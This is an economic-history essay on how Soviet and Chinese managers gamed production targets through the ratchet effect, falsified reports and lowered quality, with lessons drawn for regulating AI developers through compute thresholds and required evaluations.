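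In the party investigations that recorded the size of the shortfall, the average fraud covered 22 per cent of the plan. Directors were apparently willing to invent a fifth of their output to reach the target, but not another tenth to go well past it, as we would expect if they were thinking about the next target. Fear of discovery might also explain the pattern, since a spectacular result could attract inspectors, but the size of the frauds suggests that these managers were not especially timid. Still, 16 detected cases are a small basis for a claim about Soviet industry as a whole.

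### Chinese managers in the laboratory

Unlike the archives, an experiment can show how much a producer was able to produce. Cooper, Kagel and colleagues (1999), in *Gaming against managers in incentive systems*, had people in China play a game between firms and central planners. Each firm had either high or low productivity, which the planner could not see. The firm chose an output level, and the planner then gave it an easy or a tough contract. A productive firm could choose the output that paid best immediately, or imitate an unproductive firm in the hope of an easy contract.

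Fréchette (2014), in *Experimental Economics Across Subject Populations*, describes the experiment's 10 sessions with students and 12 with managers from the Chinese textile industry, many of whom would have known the problem from their own work. Participants played 36 games and switched roles after every six. Some students played for standard stakes, with expected earnings of about 30 yuan. The other students and all the managers played for five times as much, at a time when an associate professor earned about 1,200 yuan a month. In some sessions the instructions used the terms planners, firms and contracts, and in others they used neutral terms.

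At first, productive firms tended to choose whatever output paid best immediately, as if the planner would not react. But planners gave easier contracts to firms with low output, and as participants gained experience, more of the productive firms restricted their output to the second-lowest level. Even in the last 12 games, a sizeable share of them still had not learned to hide their productivity.

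Higher stakes made students hide what they could do more often in the early games, but made no difference by the end. Describing the game in terms of planners and firms had little effect on students playing firms. It made managers playing firms hide more often in the later rounds, and managers playing planners distinguish more sharply between high and low output. The managers' experience seems to have helped them most when they recognised the situation.

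The experiment supports the basic mechanism but also suggests that people take time to discover it. Soviet directors had years to learn, with their careers at stake. An earlier experiment by Ananish Chaudhuri, which Charness and colleagues summarise, found little ratcheting. Most players revealed their ability in the first round, and those in the planner's position often failed to use that information. Charness and colleagues suggest that the game may have been too complicated and abstract. They simplified it and found substantial ratcheting, which almost vanished when players could change partners.

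Complicated rules may weaken the effect outside the laboratory too. In field and laboratory experiments, David Huffman and co-authors found that workers on complex pay schemes put in more effort than fully rational workers would have, because the complexity obscured the incentives. An AI company with a large legal department is less likely to overlook such incentives than a worker on piece rates.

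### Did planners really ratchet?

Most writers on the Soviet economy assume that planners raised targets after good results. Granick presented statistical evidence against this in *The ministry as the maximizing unit in Soviet industry* (1980). Michael Keren replied in *The ministry, plan changes, and the ratchet in planning* (1982), using East German data to show that planners there adjusted targets after the fact, partly in response to performance. He also re-examined the Soviet sources Granick had relied on and concluded that they did show a ratchet.

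East German planners may have behaved differently from Soviet ones, and "partly" allows for other reasons to change a target. Even so, a lack of statistical evidence for ratcheting would be only weak evidence against the effect. If most directors kept their results just above 100 per cent, planners saw few outstanding results to respond to, so the data would show little ratcheting however much directors feared it.

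The claim that managers responded by producing less than they could is also open to question. *The ratchet, tautness, and managerial behavior in soviet-type economies* (Bain, Miller and colleagues, 1987), which Keren co-wrote, concludes that managers understate capacity only under certain conditions. Its model is closer to Soviet practice than the simple version of Weitzman's, because the manager receives a fixed bonus for reaching the target as well as a reward for exceeding it.

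The fixed bonus might discourage directors from hiding capacity when targets are tight. Suppose a plant can produce 1,000 tonnes and its target is 1,000. A director who produces 900 tonnes in the hope of an easier target next year loses this year's bonus. Producing 1,000 tonnes earns the bonus and gives the planner no reason to raise the target. If the target were 800 tonnes, the director could collect the bonus and still conceal 200 tonnes of capacity. Tight targets therefore leave less room for hiding, but they also give a director who falls short a stronger reason to lie.

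Bain and colleagues also show that a planner can use the ratchet to get managers to reveal how fast average capacity is growing. Roland and Szafarz (1990) add that the effect depends heavily on how the planner forms expectations and on how the manager thinks the planner forms them. Earlier models assumed that the planner mechanically projects past output forward. A more sophisticated planner would allow for managers holding back, and a manager who knew this would expect to gain less from holding back.

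Researchers studying modern companies often test for the ratchet effect by checking whether targets rise after good performance, and treat a rise as evidence that managers have a reason to hold back. *The Ratchet Effect* (Matejka, Mahlendorf and Schäffer, 2020) shows that this test can find a ratchet effect where there is none. Suppose a manager with a target of 100 sells 110 because of a new product, and can expect to sell 115 next year. If the company raises the target to 105, the new target is still easier to meet than the old one, so the manager has lost nothing by doing well.

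Matejka and colleagues therefore used nine annual surveys, from 2011 to 2019, to study how difficult managers found their targets. As in earlier research, companies raised targets after good performance. But managers who had done well tended to find the next target easier, so the researchers rejected the idea that target-setting was discouraging effort. This tendency was stronger where long-term commitments were more credible, which fits the argument of Freixas and colleagues. It was also stronger where successful managers had more private information about future performance, which suggests that companies let them keep some of the benefit of that information.

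Soviet directors may still have had something to fear, because their planners could not make credible commitments. But Keren's evidence shows only that planners raised targets after good performance, not that successful directors were worse off as a result. The false reports and the laboratory experiment are better evidence on that question, because they show people holding back when a higher result was available to them.

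### Demands on one company and demands on all

Soviet directors were cautious because good results led to higher demands later, and compute thresholds mostly lack that link. The European threshold is the same for every developer and does not fall for a company that gets unusually good results from its compute. If developers respond to the threshold, they are more likely to keep their compute just below it than to hide their capabilities from year to year. The Commission's power to designate a particular model is closer to a ratchet, because a developer that demonstrates strong capabilities can acquire new duties.

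The ratchet effect could also apply to safety work. European law requires state-of-the-art evaluations, and what counts as state of the art depends on what developers have shown to be possible. A developer that runs an unusually thorough test this year may find that the AI Office expects one every year. Like the carmaker with the cleaner engine, it might then prefer to do only slightly more than the rules require.

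The strength of this incentive depends on whose results the regulator follows. In the earlier example, with λ = 0.5 and ρ = 0.1, a manager whose own output determined the next target lost five sixths of the reward for an extra unit. If the target followed the average output of ten similar producers, an extra unit from one of them would raise it only a tenth as much, and that producer would lose a twelfth of the reward. But if regulators base their expectations on the best developer, the others can improve up to its level without raising the standard, while the leader bears the whole effect of its own improvements, so the most careful company would have the strongest reason to hold back.

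Developers could undo the benefit of averaging by agreeing to hold back. In a laboratory experiment on piece-rate work, Briggs Depew and a co-author found that the ratchet effect re-emerged when workers could communicate. AI companies talk to each other about safety standards, often for good reasons. If a ratchet is operating, the most safety-conscious developers would be expected to stop adding to their published tests and safeguards, or to describe them more vaguely, once regulators start treating those practices as the minimum for everyone. The same change at companies outside the regulators' reach would point to another cause, such as cost or competition.

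## False reports of plan fulfilment

A director who fell short of the plan could still report meeting it by counting goods that did not exist or were not finished. Soviet law treated this falsification, known as *pripiski*, as "deception of the state", and prosecutors could take offenders to court.

A figure can also mislead without anyone lying. A farm practises avoidance when it buys butter in a shop and delivers it to the state as its own. The butter is real and the purchase may be lawful, but the delivery adds nothing to the food supply. Other figures are wrong because people measure badly or have not finished measuring. Harrison cites Martha Lampland's research on Hungary in the 1950s, where officials used made-up numbers to teach farmers how to keep accounts. The numbers became fraudulent only when farmers learned to adjust them for their own benefit. Falsification therefore depends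 on what the person reporting knows, which is harder for an inspector to establish than the error itself.

### Two sets of cases

Emigrants who had worked in Soviet enterprises generally told researchers that small falsifications were widespread but large ones were rare because they were dangerous. Harrison compared their accounts with two sets of archival records.

One set comes from a crackdown that began in July 1946, when the government issued a secret decree against *pripiski*. 160 trials followed between October 1946 and June 1947. The justice ministries of the Soviet republics had to report to Moscow every month, and the nine that did so summarised 59 of the trials. Smaller republics described most of their cases, but Russia described only about a quarter of its 121, probably the more serious or complicated ones.

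The other set comes from the Communist Party's control commission, which investigated misconduct by party members. Most managers were party members. In the late 1950s the commission received more than 10,000 petitions a year and looked into about 1,000 of them. Its files for 1943 to 1962 contain 101 investigations of plan fraud. Investigators rejected 13 complaints and considered the other 88 substantiated. How the commission chose its cases is unknown, and a few that it mentioned in a 1961 report are missing from the files.

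The frauds covered an average of 25 per cent of the plan in the 10 trials for which this figure is available, and 22 per cent in 29 of the party investigations. The frauds under party investigation had lasted seven or eight months on average. The average loss to the state was about 124,000 rubles in the trials and 1.7 million in the investigations. Over the same period, the average monthly wage rose from about 570 rubles to 1,000.

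These averages describe the frauds that reached Moscow's files, so they don't contradict the emigrants. Harrison uses an analogy with scientific misconduct to estimate how many minor frauds are missing from the files. In surveys, about 17 times as many scientists admitted to lesser offences, such as dropping inconvenient data points, as to fabricating data. Suppose the same ratio held for Soviet managers, that 5 of every 100 frauds on file were minor and 95 major, and that the authorities recorded a third of all major frauds. There would then have been 285 major frauds and 4,845 minor ones for every 100 on file, and the files would include only about one in every thousand minor frauds. Nobody knows whether a third is right or whether managers resemble scientists in this way, but the files would miss most minor frauds under a wide range of assumptions.

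### Four ways to cover a shortfall

Harrison sorts the party's cases into four classes, according to how the manager covered the shortfall and who else had to cooperate. To compare the size of the frauds, he multiplies the share of the plan that was false by the length of the fraud in years. A fraud covering 20 per cent of the plan for six months therefore counts as 10 per cent.

| Class | How the manager met the target | Cases | Average size, as a share of a year's plan |
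|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden reserves | Real output from undeclared equipment, workers or land | 5 | 3 per cent (one case) |
| Borrowing from next month | Output reported before it was finished | 21 | 7 per cent |
| Simple fraud | Invented, overvalued or substandard output | 15 | 17 per cent |
| Joint schemes | False or circular sales agreed with the buyer | 23 | 18 per cent |
| Unclassified | Too little detail | 31 | 8 per cent |

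Some cases belong to more than one class, and many do not give a size, so the averages are rough.

Managers with **hidden reserves** produced the goods they reported but misreported their inputs. They left out some of the workers or machines the plant had used, which made it look more productive. Soviet law treated this as plan fraud, but it is not output falsification in the sense used here.

**Borrowing from next month** was mostly an industrial practice. On 31 August 1943, tank factory no. 255 in Chelyabinsk reported that it had met its August plan, but it did not meet it until 15 September. At the end of September, 44 per cent of that month's plan was still outstanding, and the provincial party secretary told the director to make it up by 5 October. On 2 October the factory reported 100.3 per cent for September, a figure it did not reach until 15 October, and it reported no output for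 the first half of October. The minister had meanwhile congratulated the factory on winning third prize in a national competition. The workers knew the prize was undeserved and began to grumble, which probably exposed the scheme. A factory that borrows from next month misreports when it produced its output, but its total over a longer period is roughly right.

In a **simple fraud**, the manager did not intend to make up the shortfall. A transport depot invented journeys for its drivers. A furniture factory valued its output at provisional prices higher than those the authorities later confirmed. Officials in Chelyabinsk accepted apartment blocks as finished when some had no roofs.

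**Joint schemes** were nearly all in agriculture. In November 1960 Ukraine's western provinces were 147,000 tonnes short of the 607,000 tonnes of potatoes they had to send to the industrial east. The Ukrainian government let them meet the plan with storage certificates, which were receipts for potatoes that farms would keep until spring. Leaders of the Ovruch district issued certificates for 2,000 tonnes, and the state procurement office paid the farms 680,000 rubles for them, or 340 rubles a tonne. Any farm that failed to deliver would have to buy its potatoes back at the retail price of 700 rubles a tonne.

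The farms had no potatoes to deliver in the spring, so they paid the office 1.4 million rubles. The farms' records showed that they had sold 2,000 tonnes to the state, and the office's records showed that it had bought and resold 2,000 tonnes at the planned margin. The farms lost 720,000 rubles, and the people of eastern Ukraine did not receive the potatoes.

In another kind of joint scheme, the goods existed but the state bought them twice. Officials in the Krasny Kholm district sent farm representatives to buy dairy products from shops and depots in Moscow, Leningrad and nearby towns, and the farms then resold them to the state at a loss. The operation brought in 1.5 tonnes toward a plan of 38.4 tonnes.

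### Why buyers and superiors joined in

When a supplier reports a delivery it never made, the buyer is left short and will normally complain. Some buyers kept quiet as a favour to a supplier they would need again. In the joint schemes the buyer had a stronger reason to keep quiet, because the false sale helped to meet its own plan. If the Ovruch procurement office had insisted on real potatoes, it would have had to explain a shortfall of its own. Local party leaders often helped to hide a failure, because their reputations depended on plan fulfilment in their area.

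Each additional participant made a scheme more convincing but might also talk. Harrison therefore suggests that medium-sized networks were the safest, because one or two people did not hold enough positions to support the story and a very large group was hard to keep loyal. If so, medium-sized groups should be underrepresented among the frauds that the authorities discovered. He finds that 37 of the 59 trials had one or two defendants, only six had three to five, and five had six to twelve.

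The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. Those counts add up to 48 trials, which leaves 11 unaccounted for. If those 11 were medium-sized, the gap would largely disappear. In the party investigations, 34 cases involved three to five people, nearly as many as the 39 that involved one or two. Harrison also shows that the sizes in both sets depart from a bell-shaped curve on a logarithmic scale, but this implies missing cases only if the sizes of all frauds, detected or not, followed such a curve. It is safer to conclude that big frauds needed many people, since the joint schemes involved more than 12 on average, compared with five or fewer in the other classes.

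### The Ryazan meat affair

A famous Soviet fraud took place in Ryazan, a farming province southeast of Moscow. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, wanted the country to catch up with the United States in meat production. Ryazan had delivered 48,400 tonnes of meat in 1958, and that December its party conference promised 75,000 tonnes for 1959. According to *Scandal in Riazan* (Gorlizki, 2013), one of Khrushchev's trusted officials arrived a few days later and asked for 150,000 tonnes, about three times the annual plan. The provincial party leader, Aleksei Larionov, agreed. In December 1959 the province announced that it had met this target, and the national press celebrated.

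Investigators later found that Ryazan had produced only about 60,000 tonnes. Their estimates account for nearly all of the rest:

| Source of the reported meat | Tonnes | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Ryazan's own production | About 60,000 | Genuine |
| Meat and cattle bought elsewhere, including in Moscow shops | 39,500 | Lawful, but no addition to the country's food |
| Underweight cattle counted but left on farms to fatten | 31,200 | Permitted within limits; some counted twice or invented |
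| Paper sales, with receipts for nonexistent meat | 16,800 | Fraud |

The officials seem to have relied most on the least risky methods. The purchases were legal, although they cost 237 million rubles. A government resolution allowed farms to count cattle before fattening them, and one of Larionov's deputies claimed that Khrushchev had personally approved the full 31,200 tonnes. Only the paper sales were clearly fraudulent. Gorlizki thinks the figure of 16,800 tonnes for these sales is probably an underestimate, but they still likely made up less than half of the false total.

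Most Soviet managers avoided going far beyond the plan because they feared a higher target. But Larionov gained national fame by tripling the plan, and he then promised 200,000 tonnes for 1960. The province had already slaughtered much of its herd, and its collective farms were almost 350 million rubles in debt. When statisticians in Moscow became suspicious in October 1959, Larionov and his deputy had the statisticians' inspectors recalled. The fraud came to light the following year, and Larionov killed himself in September 1960, just before he was due to lose his post.

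Gorlizki compares Ryazan with Kirov, another farming province whose leader was determined to win the meat race. Kirov also bought a lot of meat, about 37,000 tonnes in 1959, but it counted only 3,100 tonnes of cattle left to fatten and issued false receipts for less than 1,000 tonnes. He attributes the difference to trust. In Ryazan, Larionov had worked with his district leaders for years and protected them, and close allies ran the five districts with the most paper sales. Many of the same people had falsified milk deliveries in the mid-1950s. Kirov's leader dismissed subordinates so often that 40 of 42 district party leaders changed in 1954–55, and few officials would risk a serious lie for him or for each other.

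Two provinces are not enough to prove this, and Kirov had not promised to triple its deliveries in 1959, so it had a smaller shortfall to cover. But Kirov's false receipts also stayed below 1,000 tonnes in the first half of 1960, when it was under the most pressure.

### Waves of imitation

Other provinces found Ryazan's success hard to ignore. Kirov's leader later explained his unrealistic promises by saying that it was difficult to hold back when Kostroma and Tula were each aiming for three annual plans. *The Tula's «Ryazan affair»* (Kometchikov) describes the campaign for "big meat" in Tula in 1959 and 1960. Provinces could also make each other's frauds harder to sustain, because buying meat from neighbours stops working if they are all trying to buy.

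Harrison finds that the party's cases came in three waves, during the war, in 1952, and in 1960. These waves seem to reflect more than changes in enforcement. When the authorities crack down, they usually start to pursue smaller offences, which should make the average case smaller, but each additional case in a year was associated with frauds that were more than 10 per cent larger. The control commission also admitted in 1961 that it had neglected warnings about agricultural fraud, so a crackdown is unlikely to explain the last and biggest wave.

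The methods changed as well. Nearly all the wartime cases involved borrowing from the next month. Simple frauds became common in Stalin's last years, and joint schemes dominated under Khrushchev. Harrison argues that managers watched one another to learn what they could get away with, so each successful fraud encouraged more. He points out that economic growth was unusually steady in the late 1950s, so sudden hardship cannot account for the last wave. But unrealistic targets could account for some of it. Provinces all trying to please Khrushchev might have turned to the same tricks without copying each other, and the case files are not enough to separate the two explanations.

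### Grain reports in China's Great Leap Forward

The same thing happened on a much larger scale in China. In 1958 Mao Zedong launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign for rapid industrialisation and collective farming. Local officials competed to announce record harvests, which they called "sputniks" after the Soviet satellite. The announced record for rice rose from about 25 tonnes per hectare on 12 July 1958 to about 450 by 5 September.

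*Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations* (Fan, Xiong and Zhou, 2016) compares the harvests that 22 provinces reported for 1958 with later estimates of the real ones. Every province exaggerated, by 13 per cent in Jilin up to 308 per cent in Shandong, and half reported more than double their real harvest. Together they reported about 417 million tonnes and harvested about 186 million.

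China's leaders knew that the reports were inflated, but not by how much. In November 1958 the vice-premier responsible for agriculture made what he considered a cautious estimate of the national harvest, allowing for exaggeration: 425 million tonnes, or 375 million in the worst case. The true figure was about 200 million. An overseer who expects exaggeration can discount for it, but the right discount is difficult to guess without an honest figure for comparison. China had closed its private grain markets, so rising prices could not reveal the shortfall, and the statistics offices answered to the local officials whose figures they were supposed to check.

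The government acted on these numbers. It reduced the area planted with grain by about 10 per cent in 1959 and exported a record 4.2 million tonnes, although that year's harvest fell by 15 per cent. Systematic famine relief did not begin until 1961. Meng, Qian and Yared report estimates of 16.5 to 45 million deaths.

Fan and colleagues tried to work out who knew about the famine by comparing two flows of grain from 1954 to 1966. The central government decided how much each province had to send elsewhere. From 1958, provincial officials decided how much to sell back to hungry villages. In 1959 and 1960 they sold back more where the famine was worse, so they evidently knew about it. The central government did not reduce its demands on those provinces until 1961, although it had reduced demands after bad harvests in 1954 and 1956.

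This is indirect evidence about what the leaders knew. Meng and colleagues blame a procurement system that was too rigid to adjust when harvests fell. Fan and colleagues reply that the system had adjusted earlier in the decade. But a 1958 reform had tied the grain that provinces owed the central government to 1957 levels, which could explain some of the new rigidity. False reports probably delayed the relief, but it is hard to tell how much of the delay they caused.

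The central government set counties different grain yield targets depending on where they were, all of them unrealistically high. Liu and Zhou (2022), in *Radical Target Setting and China's Great Famine*, used the geographical boundaries between targets to estimate their effect, and found that the targets themselves led the state to take too much grain and contributed to the famine. Officials' career ambitions may have mattered too, but the editors of the *American Political Science Review* warned in a 2023 notice, *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura*, that errors may make the core findings of the best-known statistical study of those ambitions unreliable.

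### Was cheating equal from year to year?

Western economists who used Soviet statistics needed to know whether false reports distorted the reported growth rate. In 1956 Alec Nove argued that managers have no reason to falsify more in one year than in another, so growth rates should be about right even if the totals are too high. This became known as the law of equal cheating. Suppose real output rises from 100 to 110, and managers add 5 per cent in both years. They report 105 and then 115.5, so reported growth is still 10 per cent. But if they add 15 per cent in the second year, they report 126.5, and growth appears to be about 20 per cent.

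Ryazan clearly does not fit Nove's "law of equal cheating", which holds that the level of false reporting stays roughly constant and so does not distort growth rates. If its 1958 figure was accurate, the province's meat production rose by about 24 per cent in 1959, but it reported that production had tripled. The Chinese reports and the waves in the party's files also suggest that the level of fraud varied a great deal. Nove may still have been roughly right about longer periods. Harrison thinks that false reports are unlikely to have distorted Soviet growth much over decades, because petty fraud was fairly constant and output borrowed from a later month had to be subtracted from that month's total. Figures for individual years are less reliable, particularly during ambitious campaigns.

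### What this predicts for other numbers

Small distortions should be common wherever people report their own results, and most will never be discovered. One person can make a borderline choice about what to count and easily defend it as a mistake. Large falsifications should be rarer because they need the cooperation of people who could expose them, and they are most likely where those people benefit from the same false figure. An AI company that wanted to halve its reported training compute would need many engineers to stay silent, but it could choose the lowest of several defensible estimates with very little cooperation.

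False reports should also become more common as targets become harder to meet honestly. In Harrison's account, managers divide their effort between producing and deceiving, and turn to deception when more production becomes too costly or impossible. Ryazan's officials had bought what meat they could but still could not reach 150,000 tonnes. Developers are therefore less likely to lie outright about a compute threshold than about a demanding score. A developer can always stay below 10^25 FLOP honestly by training a smaller model, though it may not want to. If a law required a score that no existing system could achieve, developers would have to withdraw their products, persuade the regulator to change the rule, or cheat.

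## Meeting the quantity by lowering quality

A furniture factory that is behind on its plan can still produce the planned number of chairs by skipping the sanding and the second coat of varnish. Its report will be true, so an inspector who checks the books for invented output will find nothing wrong, but the buyers will get worse chairs. This is quality-for-quantity substitution, which Harrison (1998), in *Prices, Planners, and Producers*, calls fulfilling the plan to the letter and distinguishes from lying.

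### When a stronger reward does harm

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) starts from a dispute about paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity and clear writing, which the tests did not cover. Both could be right, because if two tasks compete for a person's time and the employer can measure only one, a stronger reward for the measured task draws effort away from the other.

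The best reward therefore depends on what the employer loses elsewhere. If we ignore risk, the piece rate that Holmstrom and Milgrom derive comes to b = v − s·w:

- **v** is the value of one more unit of output.
- **s** is the amount of unmeasured work that the worker gives up to produce it.
- **w** is the value of that unmeasured work.

Suppose one more chair is worth 10 rubles to the planner, and making it leaves the worker half an hour less for finishing the others.

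| Value of an hour's finishing | Value lost for each extra chair | Best piece rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 rubles | 0 rubles | 10 rubles |
| 8 rubles | 4 rubles | 6 rubles |
| 20 rubles | 10 rubles | 0 |
| 24 rubles | 12 rubles | −2 rubles |

In the second row, an extra chair adds only 6 rubles on balance, so a planner who paid the full 10 would get some chairs that take more effort than they are worth, up to 10 rubles' worth. In the last row, the planner would ideally fine workers for each chair, but workers could avoid the fine by hiding or discarding chairs, so a fixed wage is probably the planner's best option. If luck affects output and workers dislike risk, a positive piece rate should be lower still. It should be higher if the two tasks help each other, for example if looking after a machine yields both more and better chairs.

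Holmstrom and Milgrom also describe the extreme case of a builder renovating a home. The builder is willing to do a reasonable amount of work for a fixed fee and does not mind how that work is divided between care and speed. Any bonus for finishing on time, however small, would make the builder put all the effort into speed. If careless work is worthless to the homeowner, a fixed fee is best. This could explain why such bonuses are rare in home renovation but common in commercial construction, where buyers can specify and check quality. Homeowners also tend to change the design partway through, which would make a deadline hard to enforce.

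The fixed fee works only because the builder does a reasonable amount of work without a bonus. Soviet planners paid large bonuses for output. Smaller bonuses might have improved quality, but they might also have reduced output, because many directors wanted a quiet life.

Another remedy is to split the job. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that an employer should give the easily measured tasks to one person, with strong rewards, and the other tasks to someone else. Soviet factories had separate quality departments whose staff earned no bonus for extra output, but these departments reported to the director, who did earn one. *Quality, Experience, and Monopoly* (Markevich and Harrison, 2006) describes the head of one such department, at an armament factory, who refused to pass defective goods without a written order. The director gave way, but sacked him two months later.

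### Quality that buyers could see but not prove

Buyers often knew that goods were poor and accepted them anyway. Harrison and Markevich, in *The Soviet Market for Weapons*, explain this by distinguishing what a buyer can observe from what a buyer can prove to a third party. An officer can tell that a gun is unreliable, but proving this to a court or a minister takes time and expert evidence, whereas he can prove that a delivery is ten guns short just by counting.

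In their example, the army has 100,000 rubles to spend on guns, which come in two versions that look alike. A good gun costs 1,000 rubles to make and is worth 1,000 to the army, while a poor one costs 500 and is worth 250. The army and the industry therefore agree on 100 good guns at 1,000 rubles each.

The industry then delivers 100 guns, but some of them are poor. Each poor gun saves the industry 500 rubles and costs the army 750. Finding another supplier would cost the army 45,000 rubles, so it will accept up to 60 poor guns, which lose it the same amount. The army pays 100,000 rubles and gets 40 good guns worth 40,000 and 60 poor ones worth 15,000, for a total value of 55,000.

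The industry gains only 30,000 of the 45,000 rubles that the army loses. The other 15,000 is pure waste, because the poor guns cost more to make than they are worth. Both sides could do better with fewer guns:

| Delivery | Cost to the industry | Value to the army |
|---|---|---|
| 100 good guns, as agreed | 100,000 rubles | 100,000 rubles |
| 40 good and 60 poor guns | 70,000 rubles | 55,000 rubles |
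| 70 good guns | 70,000 rubles | 70,000 rubles |
| 55 good guns | 55,000 rubles | 55,000 rubles |

The industry could have made 70 good guns for what it spent on the mixed delivery, and they would have been worth 15,000 rubles more to the army. But it would then have been 30 guns short, which anyone could have proved. The industry would take that risk only if the army agreed to keep quiet about the shortfall. The army's factory inspectors often made similar deals, overlooking late deliveries in return for better weapons.

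In a market economy, the army might have bought the supplier or signed a long-term contract with it. Stalin rejected the army's proposals for more control over the defence industry, and Soviet contracts were rewritten every year. A 1929 law, tightened by decree in 1933, made managers criminally liable for poor quality, but by 1939 the decree was no longer enforced. Customers could sue for damages, but this was slow and the supplier might retaliate.

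Some defects are invisible until somebody uses the product. Testing a shell destroys it, so the Soviet army could test only a sample. Buyers in a competitive market can switch suppliers after a bad batch, but the army usually had no other supplier. Managers had little reason to fear a bad reputation either. In 1934 the managers of aircraft factory no. 24 received a reprimand for poor work and, three days later, bonuses for fulfilling the 1933 plan.

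It is hard to say how much of the poor quality was deliberate. At tank factory no. 183, only 7 per cent of the tanks the army accepted in 1942 had no recorded defects. But the factory had just been put together from plants evacuated from five places, so even a conscientious director would have struggled. Harrison and Markevich also point out that Soviet weapons were good enough to win the war, but argue that the army paid too much for weapons of that standard.

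### Unfinished apartments in Chelyabinsk

In July 1957 the Soviet government promised to end the urban housing shortage within 10 to 12 years, and local officials came under pressure to show quick results. In Chelyabinsk, builders completed more than half of the 1960 housing plan in December, as they had in the two previous years. In the last days of 1960, the city's leaders accepted as finished 36 apartment blocks totalling 50,000 square metres. According to party investigators' files that Harrison studied, the blocks lacked floors, plaster, water, drains and heating. Some had no glass in the windows, no toilets or no roof.

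Repairs cost 16 million rubles for housing added in 1958 and 11 million for housing added in 1959. A new boarding school and four of the city's six new kindergartens had to close or never opened. The city executive had illegally reduced its own construction plan for 1959, failed to complete even the reduced plan properly, and shared out a million-ruble bonus. The scandal became public because residents complained, which fits the pattern that people notice poor quality long before anyone is held responsible for it.

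Harrison classifies this case as fraud because the officials certified unfinished buildings as finished. It also involves substitution, since the buildings existed and their area counted toward the plan. If a plan specifies only square metres, a block without heating can meet it without anyone lying, but once the plan also requires heating, somebody has to sign a false certificate. Detailed standards therefore don't prevent poor work, but they make it possible to prosecute whoever falsely certifies it.

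### Tonnes, square metres and rubles

The distortion often depended on the unit of the target. Steelworks with plans in tonnes made sheet steel too thick, because orders for thin sheet made the plan harder to meet. Khrushchev complained of heavy chandeliers, whose makers also had plans in tonnes, and of oversized sofas, which were the easiest way to meet a plan in rubles. Transport depots with targets in tonne-kilometres (the weight of a load multiplied by the distance travelled) sent lorries on useless journeys.

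Changing the unit could reverse the problem. Sheet glass tended to be too heavy when plans were set in tonnes. Merchants and Mechanics' *An Economic History of Russia* (2017), which draws on Alec Nove's work, reports that plate glass came out too thin when the plan was in square metres. Most such examples come from Soviet speeches and publications, whose authors had reason to choose striking cases, so they show that the distortions happened but not how common they were.

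The most famous example, a nail factory, is probably apocryphal, and nobody seems to have found a record of it. In the usual version, the factory made only tiny nails when its target was the number of nails, and only huge ones after planners changed the target to weight. The Soviet satirical magazine *Krokodil* published a cartoon, reportedly in 1954, of a manager who had met his plan with a single gigantic nail. In 1957 *Newsweek* reported the story as fact and placed the factory in a city on the Volga. Time's *Russia* told it as a hypothetical, adding that a target in rubles would produce a "Solid Gold Nail Factory".

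Harrison's 1998 article has more systematic evidence. Some industries credited factories with one average price for several grades of a product, so a factory could meet its ruble target with less effort by making the lower grades. Harrison also separates features that a customer can check on delivery, such as a machine's size and power, from those that show only in use, such as durability and energy efficiency. According to the records, the features of Soviet machinery that customers could check on delivery improved more or less continuously in the 1930s. Those that showed only in use probably got worse during the first five-year plan, from 1928 to 1932, and recovered later. We would expect this pattern if factories were neglecting what nobody recorded, although inexperienced workers and new factories could also have produced it.

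### Why more indicators helped little

Planners knew about these problems and responded by giving factories targets for costs, wages and the assortment of products as well as total output. But each new target had side effects. For instance, a factory ordered to cut costs had a reason not to improve its products.

The targets also conflicted, and a director who could not meet them all would naturally choose the one that mattered most for the bonus. In the system Harrison describes, rewards depended on the output plan, not on the assortment plan that specified the mix of grades, so the extra target changed little. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's terms, a new measure helps only if it covers the neglected work and carries enough weight to compete with the old one.

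More targets also meant more work for planners, and more errors and delays. But planners could not easily go back to a short list, because factories tended to stop making goods that were not in the plan, such as frying pans or electric irons, and use the capacity for goods that were.

### New products at inflated prices

Between 1928 and 1950, planners measured most output in the "unchanged prices of 1926/27" to stop factories from meeting ruble targets by raising prices. But a product introduced later had no 1926/27 price, so someone had to invent one. In the early years the producer did this, usually basing the price on costs at the start of production, when a new product is most expensive to make.

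Suppose an old lathe has a plan price of 1,000 rubles and costs 1,000 to make. A new model costs 2,000 at first, so the factory sets its price at 2,000. After a year of practice the cost has fallen to 1,200, but the plan price stays at 2,000. The factory can now meet an output target of 1 million rubles either with 1,000 old lathes, which cost 1 million to make, or with 500 new ones, which cost 600,000. If the new lathe is only slightly better, customers are much worse off, since they get half as many.

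The economist Joseph Berliner described "simulated innovation", in which a factory made a trivial change to an old product, or even made it worse, to justify a higher price. Harrison found no direct evidence of this before 1950, though it became a recognised practice after the war.

Evidence that new products raised the "unchanged" prices is stronger. After several years of rapid inflation, output in 1935 should have been much smaller in 1926/27 prices than in current prices. This was true of the light and food industries, where products changed slowly. In heavy industry, which included machinery and had many new products, the two figures were almost the same. Machinery prices had risen less than most, which may explain part of the difference. A reform that year gave planners more control over new prices, and Harrison concludes that it did not cause the general rise in prices that some historians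 had suspected.

This inflation could build up over decades as one new product replaced another, whereas a factory had to subtract borrowed output from a later month. The US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) thought it biased official Soviet growth rates upward, especially for machinery, where products are complex and varied.

### Reports that are easy to count and hard to judge

In AI regulation, this kind of gaming is most likely where a developer must produce something that is easier to count than to judge. In Europe, providers of systemic-risk models must evaluate them and document the tests. A regulator can easily prove that a document is missing, but needs expertise and access to the model to prove that the tests were weak. Developers are therefore likely to file nearly all the required documents, while the quality of their testing varies much more. If outside testers repeatedly found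 serious problems that a developer's own tests had missed, that would be some evidence that the developer was meeting the requirement by lowering the quality of its tests. The evidence would be stronger if the developer tested thoroughly for faults that annoy customers but poorly for faults that mainly harm other people.

Required test scores carry a similar risk, because a developer can tune a model to the test. If the threshold is on compute instead, the developer could rely more on inputs that aren't counted.

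Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument suggests that regulators should be wary of attaching large rewards or penalties to a score if they cannot check what it omits. Europe requires providers to evaluate their models but sets no pass mark, which is the kind of weak incentive Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend for such cases. It gives developers little reason to tune a model to the test. But a fixed fee works for the homeowner only if the builder would do a decent job anyway, and a test without a pass mark likewise relies on developers already wanting their models to be safe.

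## Training-compute thresholds

Developers have to estimate how much compute goes into a particular model, often before training has finished, because no instrument in a data centre shows the figure. They also have to decide which of their computing work to include. People can honestly disagree about both the estimate and what to include, which gives developers room to game the figure.

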